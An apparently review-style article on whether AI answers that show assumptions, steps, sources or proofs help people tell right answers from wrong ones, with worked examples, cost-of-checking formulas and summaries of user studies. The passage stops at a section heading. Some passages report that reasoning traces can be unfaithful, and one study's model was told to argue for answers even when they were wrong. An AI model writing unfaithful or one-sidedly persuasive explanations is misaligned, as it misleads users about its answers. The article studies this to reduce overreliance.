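# Showing assumptions and checkable steps in AI answers: effects on understanding and trust

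## What intermediate evidence and calibrated trust are

An AI system may show how it reached an answer by reporting how it read the question, listing its steps, quoting the documents it drew on, or supplying a proof that a second program can check. Intermediate evidence is any such material between the request and the answer that a person or a program can inspect. The people who build and study these systems hope it will help readers understand the answer better and trust it to the right degree, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Studies need to measure these two effects separately, because an explanation can leave someone feeling well informed but no better at spotting a wrong answer.

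Suppose a shop took $9,000 from 100 orders and later refunded 10 of them, worth $1,800. The owner asks an AI system for the average order value. With the refunded orders counted, the average is 9,000/100 = $90. Without them, it is 7,200/90 = $80. Both calculations are correct. If the owner wanted the average without refunded orders and receives $90, a line reading "refunded orders counted" will reveal the problem, but rechecking the division won't. Now suppose the system subtracts the refunded money from the total but leaves the refunded orders in the count, and reports 7,200/100 = $72. The stated assumption, "refunds excluded", is what the owner wanted, so the owner can find the mistake only by checking the working.

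### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence lets a reader answer a different question.

| Evidence | Question for the reader | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated assumption | Did the system take the request as I meant it? | "Refunded orders left out" |
| Plan | Is this a sensible route to the answer? | Drop refunded orders, add up the rest, divide by their number |
| Step | Does this line follow from the earlier ones? | 7,200/90 = 80 |
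| Source passage | Does the record support this figure? | The ten refund entries in the shop's books |
| Test | Does the method work on a case with a known answer? | Orders of $60 and $100, the second refunded, should give $60; the faulty method gives $30 |
| Proof | Does the conclusion follow in every case the statement covers? | An argument that the formula gives the average of the unrefunded orders for any list that has some |

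A stated assumption is a choice that the request left open and that the system reports making. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) begins with an invented case similar to the shop's. An analyst asks an assistant how many items bought in November were returned. The assistant answers 5, the number of units, but the analyst wanted the number of distinct products, which was 2. He had read the explanation and skimmed the code, but didn't notice the mismatch until colleagues who had counted by hand disagreed.

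It also matters whether an assumption came from the user or the model. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) proposes an "Assumption Ledger", a running list that separates what the user has committed to from what the model inferred, so that the user can endorse or dispute each entry. Plans can also contain unstated assumptions. In one plan from *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the AI looks for the issues that customers mention most often in their reviews. This step relies on the assumption that frequent mention is a sign of importance, and a quiz attached to the plan asks participants to think about that assumption.

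Steps and source passages help readers in different ways, even when they appear together. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty extending the multilateral trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. The paper's system splits this claim into three smaller facts and retrieves documents for each. The list of facts shows a reader how the system divided the work, but the reader needs the documents to find out whether every member is a party. Verifiability is how far the material shown lets a reader establish whether the answer is correct. Showing more material does not by itself make an answer more verifiable. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate a web browser, describes complete logs in which abandoned searches and failed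 clicks bury the few entries worth checking.

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of this trace. A trace can be easy to follow but unfaithful, meaning it is not the reasoning that produced the answer.

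Software can do some of the checking. Step-level verification means judging each step of a solution separately, rather than judging only the final answer, as is usual. A person can do this, and so can a process reward model, which developers train to score each step. In the $72 calculation, such a model should give the division a low score. A proof assistant such as Lean is stricter because it accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

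Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, separate the claim (what the author states), the artefact (what the software runs) and the verdict (what the software reports). Even a reliable tool guarantees only that the verdict is correct for the artefact, not that the artefact matches the claim. Lean could accept a proof that the shop's average order is $80 when the owner wanted the figure with refunds counted. Passing tests have the same limit, since whoever wrote them may also have misread the request. Eigner and colleagues therefore split a claim in two whenever one reading could be true and the other false. "The average order is $90" would become two claims, and the software would confirm one and refute the other.

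### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with machines such as autopilots and factory controls, makes the usual distinction: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." Researchers usually measure trust with ratings. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or rejects the answer. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. The shop's owner may trust the system and still redo the sum because the figure is going to a bank, or may doubt the system and use its answer anyway because there is no time to do anything else.

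Overreliance is accepting an answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Lee and See give examples of both from before modern AI. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

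Calibrated trust is harder to define. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 65 papers and found no agreed definition. Some authors mean a match between perceived and actual performance, while others mean the share of answers that people rightly accept or rightly reject. The most useful definition for intermediate evidence is the stricter one, under which trust in each answer is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong.

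A reader can know how accurate a system is overall without knowing which of its answers to trust. Someone who knows that a system gets three answers in four right, and gives every answer a 75% chance of being correct, is right on average but can't tell which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for models judging their own answers. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also means discarding more than half of its correct ones, because the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones so poorly. Steps and assumptions are valuable to the extent that they help the reader tell which answers are right.

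People's ratings of their trust don't measure whether that trust is calibrated. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people flawed chains of reasoning. Their reported trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and those who missed the flaw still reported high trust.

Agreement with the AI is also a poor measure of reliance, because an owner who has already worked out $80 and then reads $80 agrees without relying on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which addressed this problem by collecting the person's own answer before showing the AI's. Of the 22, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. That imbalance is a weakness, because a display that makes people warier of wrong answers can also make them warier of right ones. *Graphionale* (2026) compared reasoning drawn as a graph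 with reasoning written as text. With the graph, participants who enjoy effortful thinking showed a larger drop in misplaced trust but also a larger rise in misplaced distrust.

### Measures

Discrimination combines both errors into one number, the share of correct answers a person accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero.

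People can trust an AI's answers more without getting better at judging which ones are correct. In an invented example, people accept 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones when the AI doesn't show its working, and 90% and 70% when it does. Trust ratings would probably rise, and researchers who looked only at correct answers would report a success. But discrimination, the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, would still be 20 percentage points.

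Whether accepting more answers does harm depends on how often the system is right. If it is right half the time, people make the correct decision (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one) in 60% of cases both before and after the increase in acceptance. If it is right 90% of the time, correct decisions rise from 76% to 84%. If it is right 30% of the time, they fall from 52% to 48%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model of advice-taking: a general willingness to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. People can therefore get better results without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at least while the system is usually right and its occasional errors do little harm.

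Palod and colleagues gave recent school-leavers eight hard science and mathematics problems each, with the AI wrong on half. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of correct answers and 54.2% of wrong ones, a difference, or discrimination, of about 6 points. People who also saw the full reasoning trace accepted 75.0% and 54.0%, a difference of 21 points. Palod and colleagues call traces persuasive but not informative, since people caught no more of the wrong answers. By the discrimination measure, the trace did help, because people accepted more of the correct answers. Neither interpretation is secure, because with 25 people in each group, each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, and the 15-point gain in discrimination is only about one and a half times its standard error.

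Studies of error-finding describe the same behaviour from the other side. Detection is noticing that a solution contains an error. A false alarm is reporting an error in a solution that has none. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate equals discrimination, provided that people reject exactly the answers in which they report an error. Some researchers prefer the measure from signal detection theory, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply to tests of how well employees check AI output. It converts each rate to its position on a bell curve before subtracting:

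d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

In the invented figures, detection falls from 40% to 30%, false alarms fall from 20% to 10%, and d′ rises from 0.59 to 0.76. The two measures can therefore give different results for small changes, so a comparison between studies has to use the same one throughout.

Peh and colleagues also warn that a test which scores only detection rewards people for suspecting every answer. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 125 participants each judged ten solutions, nine of which had a planted error. A participant who marked all ten as wrong would have scored 90%, above the 85.6% average for the best of the four displays. To guard against guessing, Zhou and colleagues also measured localization, which means naming the step that contains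 the error. For the $72 answer, a participant would have to say "you divided by 100 instead of 90" rather than only detect that "something is off." Localization is harder than detection and more useful to someone who has to fix the answer.

Confidence is a probability judgement, and studies measure it in two ways. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely the AI's answer was to be correct. Longer explanations raised their estimates even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people decided whether they could rely on a verdict and then said how sure they were of that decision. The two measures are not interchangeable, because a reader who is very sure that an answer is wrong would give a low number on the first and a high number on the second.

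Time is the last common measure, and the most ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues treat the seconds spent on each solution as a rough sign of effort, which is part of the burden of checking. But a reader may be fast because the display is clear or because they aren't reading it. Peh and colleagues leave time out of their scores because a candidate who passes on the AI's output without reading it always finishes first.

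### What each kind of study can establish

The evidence comes from several kinds of work. A theory shows what follows if its assumptions hold, but not whether real readers behave that way. An experiment that randomly assigns people to see the steps or not can show that the steps caused a difference, though only for those people and those tasks. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants and 7 used a simulated AI. Tests on models are easy to repeat hundreds of times, but they measure what a model can find or produce, which may be a poor guide to human readers. For example, when Peh and colleagues told an AI to play careless job candidates, it mostly acted carefully anyway. A case report, such as the single two-claim run in which Eigner and colleagues tried out their method, shows that something can happen but not how often. Records of use, surveys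 and interviews come closest to ordinary work, but people choose for themselves when to check. They may check most where they already suspect a mistake, so a link between checking and errors does not show what the checking achieved. Close observation also comes near to ordinary work. Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts verify AI-written analyses and saw them start by asking what the AI had done, then turn to whether the data made sense once something looked wrong. This describes how people check but does not measure how many more errors they would catch with better evidence.

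## Theory: when a checkable step or assumption should help

### The verifiability argument

Showing people the reasons for an AI's answer often fails to improve their decisions. In early studies that seemed to show a benefit, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, who would have done better still by copying its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 online participants either labeled beer and book reviews as positive or negative, where the AI was right 84% of the time, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test, where it was right 65% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short argument for the answer.

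On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. Adding explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without explanations and 88% with phrases highlighted as explanations. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Participants got feedback after every review, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they found these mistakes easy to spot and learned to rely on the AI less.

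To explain the disappointing results, two members of that team later argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, a person has to believe it, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. They can then accept the good answers and solve only the mazes where the AI failed, so they can benefit even from an AI that is less accurate than they are.

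Computer scientists know many problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. For example, finding a way to color a large network with three colors so that no two connected points match can take a very long search, but checking a proposed coloring only requires looking at each connection once.

Verification can also be partial. If a path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them does little to verify the answer. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each would help, though a reader would still have to trust that no shorter paths exist.

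They argue that most decision tasks do not allow easy verification with any kind of explanation. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason. In their example, it labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. A reader would have to read the whole review to discover the mistake. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a reader who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. In other cases, nothing in the file can confirm the answer, as when a court wants to know whether a defendant will reoffend. A highlighted sentence works much better for a factual question, such as where Einstein was born, if the reader trusts the source.

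Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with the AI's help did better than either the AI or people alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not, and in the remaining three, they also did so without explanations. This pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known, which could have led them to call an explanation verifiable because it worked. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out that this line of work had no formal measure of verifiability, and proposes one based on whether a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

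The argument also makes faithfulness less important. Fok and Weld say that, for a single decision, the reasoning shown need not be how the AI found the answer, as long as a reader can use it to check the answer. A complete list of a large model's weights would be faithful but useless to a reader. Their claim seems right for a proof or a path through a maze, but less so for a stated assumption, which can mislead if the calculation did not follow it, as with the shop's $72 average.

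### Good decisions and lucky ones

By the usual standard, people rely on an AI appropriately when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that it depends partly on luck. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time at some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in a rare case where it is wrong, this standard counts that as overreliance. Fok and Weld propose strategy-graded reliance instead, under which a person relies appropriately by accepting the AI's answer whenever they should expect it to be better than their own.

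Reliance can also be perfect when graded by outcomes and still produce poor results. In another of their examples, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people see exactly when it is right. With perfect reliance on the AI, Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, gets 82% of answers right, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, gets 55%.

These objections apply less to discrimination averaged over many decisions. Accepting one wrong answer may be bad luck, but someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often is not telling them apart. Even then, the person may not be at fault, because the material shown may contain nothing that reveals the mistakes.

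In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. People can do worse than this ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or by following it on the wrong occasions, which the researchers call discrimination loss. They note that an explanation derived only from the case and the AI's answer would never change the ideal decision-maker's choice, because the ideal decision-maker could already have worked out everything in it. For real people, then, the benefit of such an explanation has to come from saving effort. A passage from an outside source, by contrast, can supply facts that the reader did not have.

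### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and accept the answer when checking does not seem worth it. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who chose which of four exits a maze led to. In most of the studies, a simulated AI was right 80% of the time, and when it was wrong, the path it drew went through a wall.

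Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the drawn path would make no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small mazes, because these are easy to solve without it, and the results matched. They expected the path to help in medium mazes but found no clear effect. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow than a drawn path and worked no better than showing no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for a correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But real explanations are rarely this helpful, because nothing guarantees that an AI's mistake will show up in its reasoning.

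A formula makes the trade-off explicit:

net value of checking = p·d·L − c − (1 − p)·f·R

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the share of wrong answers that the check detects, L is the loss avoided by catching a wrong answer, and c is the effort of checking. The last term covers false alarms. In it, f is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, and R is the effort of redoing a correct answer.

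Suppose that an AI is wrong 10% of the time and catching a mistake saves 100 minutes. A check takes 5 minutes and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, each of which then takes 20 minutes to redo. If the check detects 80% of mistakes, it saves an average of 8 − 5 − 1.8 = 1.2 minutes per answer. If it detects only 60%, the result is 6 − 5 − 1.8 = −0.8, a loss of 0.8 minutes per answer. The check saves time only if it detects more than 68% of mistakes.

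Good intermediate evidence can raise d or lower c and f, and it can help without exposing every mistake. A stated assumption that takes half a minute to read, catches 30% of mistakes and causes no false alarms would be worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 minutes, about twice as much as the five-minute check that catches 80%. Evidence can also make checking less worthwhile. If a long reasoning trace stretches that five-minute check to ten minutes without improving detection, the check's value falls from 1.2 to −3.8 minutes.

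The same time losses determine how suspicious a reader should be. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule from signal detection theory, which here gives a threshold of (0.9/0.1) × (20/100) = 1.8. The reader should reject an answer only if what they see is at least 1.8 times as likely with a wrong answer as with a right one. If a missed mistake wasted 1,000 minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.18, and even a faint doubt would justify a redo. On this view, a reader relies too much on AI when they demand too much evidence of a mistake before rejecting an answer, given how much time a mistake would waste.

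*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar formula, without false alarms, to model how employees decide whether to hand work to an AI and how carefully to check it. Very small differences in checking ability can lead to completely different behavior, because they can put one person just above the break-even point and another just below it. The employee and the employer may also disagree about L. If the person checking bears only half of the 100-minute loss, the check that was worth +1.2 minutes is worth −2.8 to them. It then makes sense for them to skip the check, even though it would benefit the group as a whole.

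Checking is usually a matter of degree. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to look for a mistake, with diminishing returns from longer searches. In one example, a mistake takes five minutes to find on average and causes a ten-hour loss if nobody finds it. Checking then stops being worthwhile once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.85%. At any higher error rate, a worker who knows the rate lets mistakes through at that same 0.85% rate, so a more accurate AI saves the worker time but does not make the finished work more accurate. Making mistakes easier to find saves time and also makes the finished work more accurate, at least when the AI's error rate is well above the threshold. The model thus gives Fok and Weld's argument a mathematical form.

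All these models assume that each person decides alone whether to check. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated people also copy colleagues who use AI output unchecked. Making checking easier is not enough to stop them, and showing them that others check works better.

### Long solutions and false assumptions

The reliability of each step matters more as solutions get longer. If each step is 98% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Real errors probably cluster, because a problem that causes one slip is likely to cause others, and in that case more than 67% of solutions would be free of errors. A solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose link between whether a model's reasoning trace is correct and whether its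 answer is.

Checking along the way can stop errors from building up. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) analyzes a chain in which each stage uses the previous stage's output, and a check can remove inherited errors but not new ones. If each stage has a 2% error rate and checks remove half of the inherited errors, the output has about a 4% chance of being wrong under the paper's formula, however long the chain. Without checks, the chance after 20 stages is 33%. Even with perfect checks, the chance would be 2%, because the latest stage can introduce a new error.

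Splitting a solution into steps also makes errors easier to fix, since someone who finds the error at step 15 can keep the first 14 steps. But false alarms accumulate across steps, as errors do. A checker who wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps has an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a flawless 20-step solution.

Valid steps guarantee a true conclusion only if they start from true premises. An AI can therefore reason correctly and still give a wrong answer if it has misread the request, as in the refund example, or assumed something false about the world. If it assumes an average speed of 100 km/h for a 600 km drive, it will correctly calculate six hours, but the drive will take seven and a half if the roads allow an average of only 80 km/h.

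If an AI interprets a request correctly 80% of the time and then gets all 20 steps right 67% of the time, it gives the answer the user needed about 53% of the time. Correcting every faulty step would raise this to 80%, while correcting every misreading instead would raise it to 67%. Misreadings often take less effort to catch than faulty steps, because users know what they meant. However, checking an assumption about road speeds may take some research, and readers are unlikely to question an assumption that the AI never states.

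### The fluency account

A rival theory is that people accept fluent reasoning because it sounds right, whether or not it is correct. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) traces this idea to psychological research on mental shortcuts, in which people judge whether an answer sounds like it comes from someone who understands, instead of the harder question of whether each step follows. Bansal and colleagues mention that people may also accept the reasoning because they assume a speaker is telling the truth until something makes them suspicious.

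If this happens, reasoning steps should reduce the evidence people need before accepting any answer, without much changing their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Accuracy alone may not reveal such a change. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared two ways of presenting AI advice and found similar overall accuracy, although people who received direct recommendations required less evidence.

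It can be rational to accept an explanation without checking it. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explanation as a search for an idea that the listener already has and the explainer can build on. If the explainer knows 100 concepts and the listener shares four of them, the search takes 20 attempts on average. Even two honest and motivated people may reasonably give up before then, leaving the listener to rely on trust. Truong and colleagues worry that language models can then offer a compelling but spurious explanation, and that people will stop asking for a real one.

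The fluency and cost-benefit accounts can both be true, because fluent reasoning may lead a reader to underestimate p, the chance that the answer is wrong. In the earlier example, a reader who thinks the AI is wrong 5% of the time instead of 10% would value the better check at −2.9 minutes and skip it. Lijo calculates that when the AI makes many errors, a worker who believes it is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra mistakes.

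### Predictions that separate the accounts

Many displays of reasoning make an answer both easier to check and more impressive, so simply comparing answers with and without reasoning can't show which effect is responsible. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on chatbots that speak for organizations, distinguishes cues that make verification easier from cues that make an answer seem more authoritative or complete. The two effects are easiest to tell apart in an experiment that changes one kind of cue and holds the other fixed.

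| Change to the display or task | If people accept what they can verify | If people accept what sounds fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Same steps in smoother prose | Little change | More right and wrong answers accepted |
| Mistake easier to see, same prose | Fewer wrong answers accepted | Little change |
| Fluent reasoning that readers cannot check | Little change | More right and wrong answers accepted |
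| Harder task, equally easy check | Evidence helps more | No extra benefit |

People who saw written maze directions accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw none, which is some evidence against the idea that any explanation increases trust. But a list of turns is hardly persuasive prose, and more persuasive explanations might still increase trust. Raising the stakes is a poor way to test between the two accounts, because theories of mental shortcuts also predict that people will think harder when more depends on the answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models persuaded people of false answers to scientific reasoning questions, though less so when people could learn from feedback that the model was unreliable. Either account could explain that result, so feedback is a poor test too.

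Longer reasoning might also make readers more suspicious, so that they reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *Beyond Accuracy*, where five language models judged restaurant recommendations. As the reasoning became more detailed, the models went from rejecting 39% of correct recommendations to rejecting 60%. They caught at least 99% of the mistakes at every level of detail, so detection could hardly improve. The models could always see the evidence of each mistake, and no people took part, so human readers may react differently.

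An experiment could test all three possibilities by showing people right and wrong answers with reasoning in either smooth or clumsy prose, and by varying how easy the mistakes in the wrong answers are to find. If verification matters more, people should reject answers with easily found mistakes in both styles. If fluency matters more, they should accept more of the smooth answers, including those with easily found mistakes. If longer reasoning makes people suspicious, they should reject more of the correct answers that have it.

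## Experiments that show readers the model's reasoning

In several recent experiments relevant to these predictions, participants answer questions or judge answers with an AI's help. The researchers vary how much of the model's reasoning participants see, how sound the reasoning is, or how confident it sounds.

### Traces and summaries on law-school questions

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people in the United States ten logic questions like those in law-school admission tests, with a chatbot beside each question. Of these people, 187 saw only the chatbot's answer, and 189 saw the answer with a short summary of its reasoning. The other 183 watched the full reasoning trace appear and could then press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose questions on which the chatbot was right half the time, so anyone who copied all its answers would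 have scored 5 out of 10. They predicted before the study that showing the reasoning in either form would raise scores.

| Average result | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimates of their own scores | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Interest and excitement (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

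Summaries of the model's reasoning raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations but did not raise scores. Given the group sizes, the margin of error on the difference in scores is about 0.3 questions, so a summary is unlikely to have raised scores by more than a quarter of a question. This is the study's most reliable result, because both groups used the same model, GPT-5. One limitation is that people who saw reasoning also had to rate its usefulness after every question, which may have made them pay more attention to it than usual.

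Scores were 0.72 questions lower with the full trace, or about half a standard deviation, but the trace came from a different model. GPT-5's full traces are hidden, so Fernandes and colleagues used another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. Both models got five of the ten questions right, so the gap can't be explained by one group having a less accurate assistant. But the models may write differently, and one model's mistakes may be easier to believe than the other's. The groups also differed in the button, which the researchers included to encourage people to think for themselves before seeing the answer. They expected it to raise scores if it had any effect, but some people may have skipped an answer that would have helped them. A cleaner experiment would compare full traces with summaries of those same traces.

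All three groups overestimated their scores, by 1.74 questions with the answer only and 2.44 with the full trace. These two groups' estimates of their own scores were almost identical. The gap was wider with the full trace because people in that group did worse without noticing, not because they gave higher estimates. In every group, people's confidence in an answer was only about five to seven points higher (out of 100) when it was right than when it was wrong.

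Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistook a pleasant, fluent interaction for good performance. In their statistical model, people who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting overestimated their performance more, even after accounting for trust. The indirect effect through interest and excitement was small, at about 0.07 standard deviations. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since people who think they did well may enjoy the session more.

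The researchers also seem to misread the cost-benefit account when they treat their results as evidence against it. They take it to predict that effortful explanations reduce overreliance. In the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easier, so a long trace that is tiring to read should not help. Participants' comments fit this reading better. One called the responses "so incredibly long", and some asked the chatbot to shorten them. About 35% of the full-trace group described taking the chatbot's answers with little evaluation of their own, compared with 28% of the summary group. Only 21% and 29%, respectively, described working out an answer first and then comparing it with the model's.

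### An opposite result on similar questions

Explanations substantially improved accuracy in another experiment with law-school questions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten questions each, six of which ChatGPT-5 answered correctly. The 20 people who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while another 20 who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right. The explanation group agreed with 89% of the model's correct answers, compared with 63% in the answer-only group, and replaced 48% of its wrong answers with the right one, compared with 28%. Both differences are what one would expect if the explanations helped people check the answers.

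The difference is too large to be explained by chance in who joined which group. The choice of questions is a bigger worry. Each person saw only four wrong answers, so the result depends on whether the explanations for those four had visible flaws. The groups without explanations also performed very differently in the two studies. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who saw only the answer scored more than one question higher than the AI, so they had less to gain from explanations. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, they scored lower than they would have by copying every AI answer.

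The kind of explanation may matter too. Cohen and colleagues also tried the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment, and people who saw these got only 55.5% right. So neither study shows whether explanations in general help with logic questions.

The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people have to work out the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. The difference between verbal and visual questions may arise because a reader can check a verbal argument against the wording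 of the question more easily than a description of a visual pattern against the picture, though the experiments did not test this.

### Arguments for and against an answer

In the false-trust study by Palod and colleagues, five groups of 25 recent school-leavers judged answers to hard science and mathematics problems. One group saw only the answer, and another saw the answer with a full trace. A third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw an argument for the answer, written afterwards by a second model that was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The fifth saw one argument for the answer and one against it.

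| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The full trace did just as well as the paired arguments on the discrimination measure, although Palod and colleagues conclude that only the paired arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the paired arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, so the better display depends on how often the AI is right. If acceptance rates stayed the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would make the correct decision in 72% of cases with the full trace and 66% with the paired arguments. With an AI that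 was right only 20% of the time, the figures would be 52% and 56%.

The evidence that either paired arguments or the full trace works better than the answer alone is weak. For each, the gain in discrimination is about one and a half times its standard error. Palod and colleagues report that the odds of judging an answer correctly were 28% lower with the answer alone than with paired arguments, a statistically significant difference (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.97). But comparing the two groups' accuracy directly (53.1% and 60.4%, from about 190 judgements each) gives an interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.5 to 1.1, which is consistent with no difference.

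In their statistical model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were also 1.7 times as high with the one-sided argument as with the paired arguments. This suggests that a system that argues for its answer should also give the case against it. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether giving both arguments is better than giving none.

The researchers deliberately gave participants solutions they could not verify. The problems came from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, and the researchers wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, which gave them a reason to be careful, but being careful could help only so much. In one example in the paper, the AI evaluates an integral correctly. The argument against its answer lists mistakes that someone might make, such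 as getting a sign wrong, but does not identify one in the solution. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether the warning applies.

Compared with the one-sided argument, the paired arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points, but also of right answers by 6. They may therefore have worked partly by making readers more suspicious in general. Readers given material they could check might reject the wrong answers without rejecting as many right ones.

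After judging each answer, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached that answer. They said yes for 57% of the full traces and 83% of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards. An explanation can evidently seem to reveal the model's reasoning without being faithful to it.

Acceptance rates calculated from the published percentages also differed with people's ratings of the trace. When people called it helpful, they accepted most answers, whether right (about 89%) or wrong (about 84%). When they called it unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. People may have called some traces unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer, so the ratings don't prove that feeling informed caused the mistakes.

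### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

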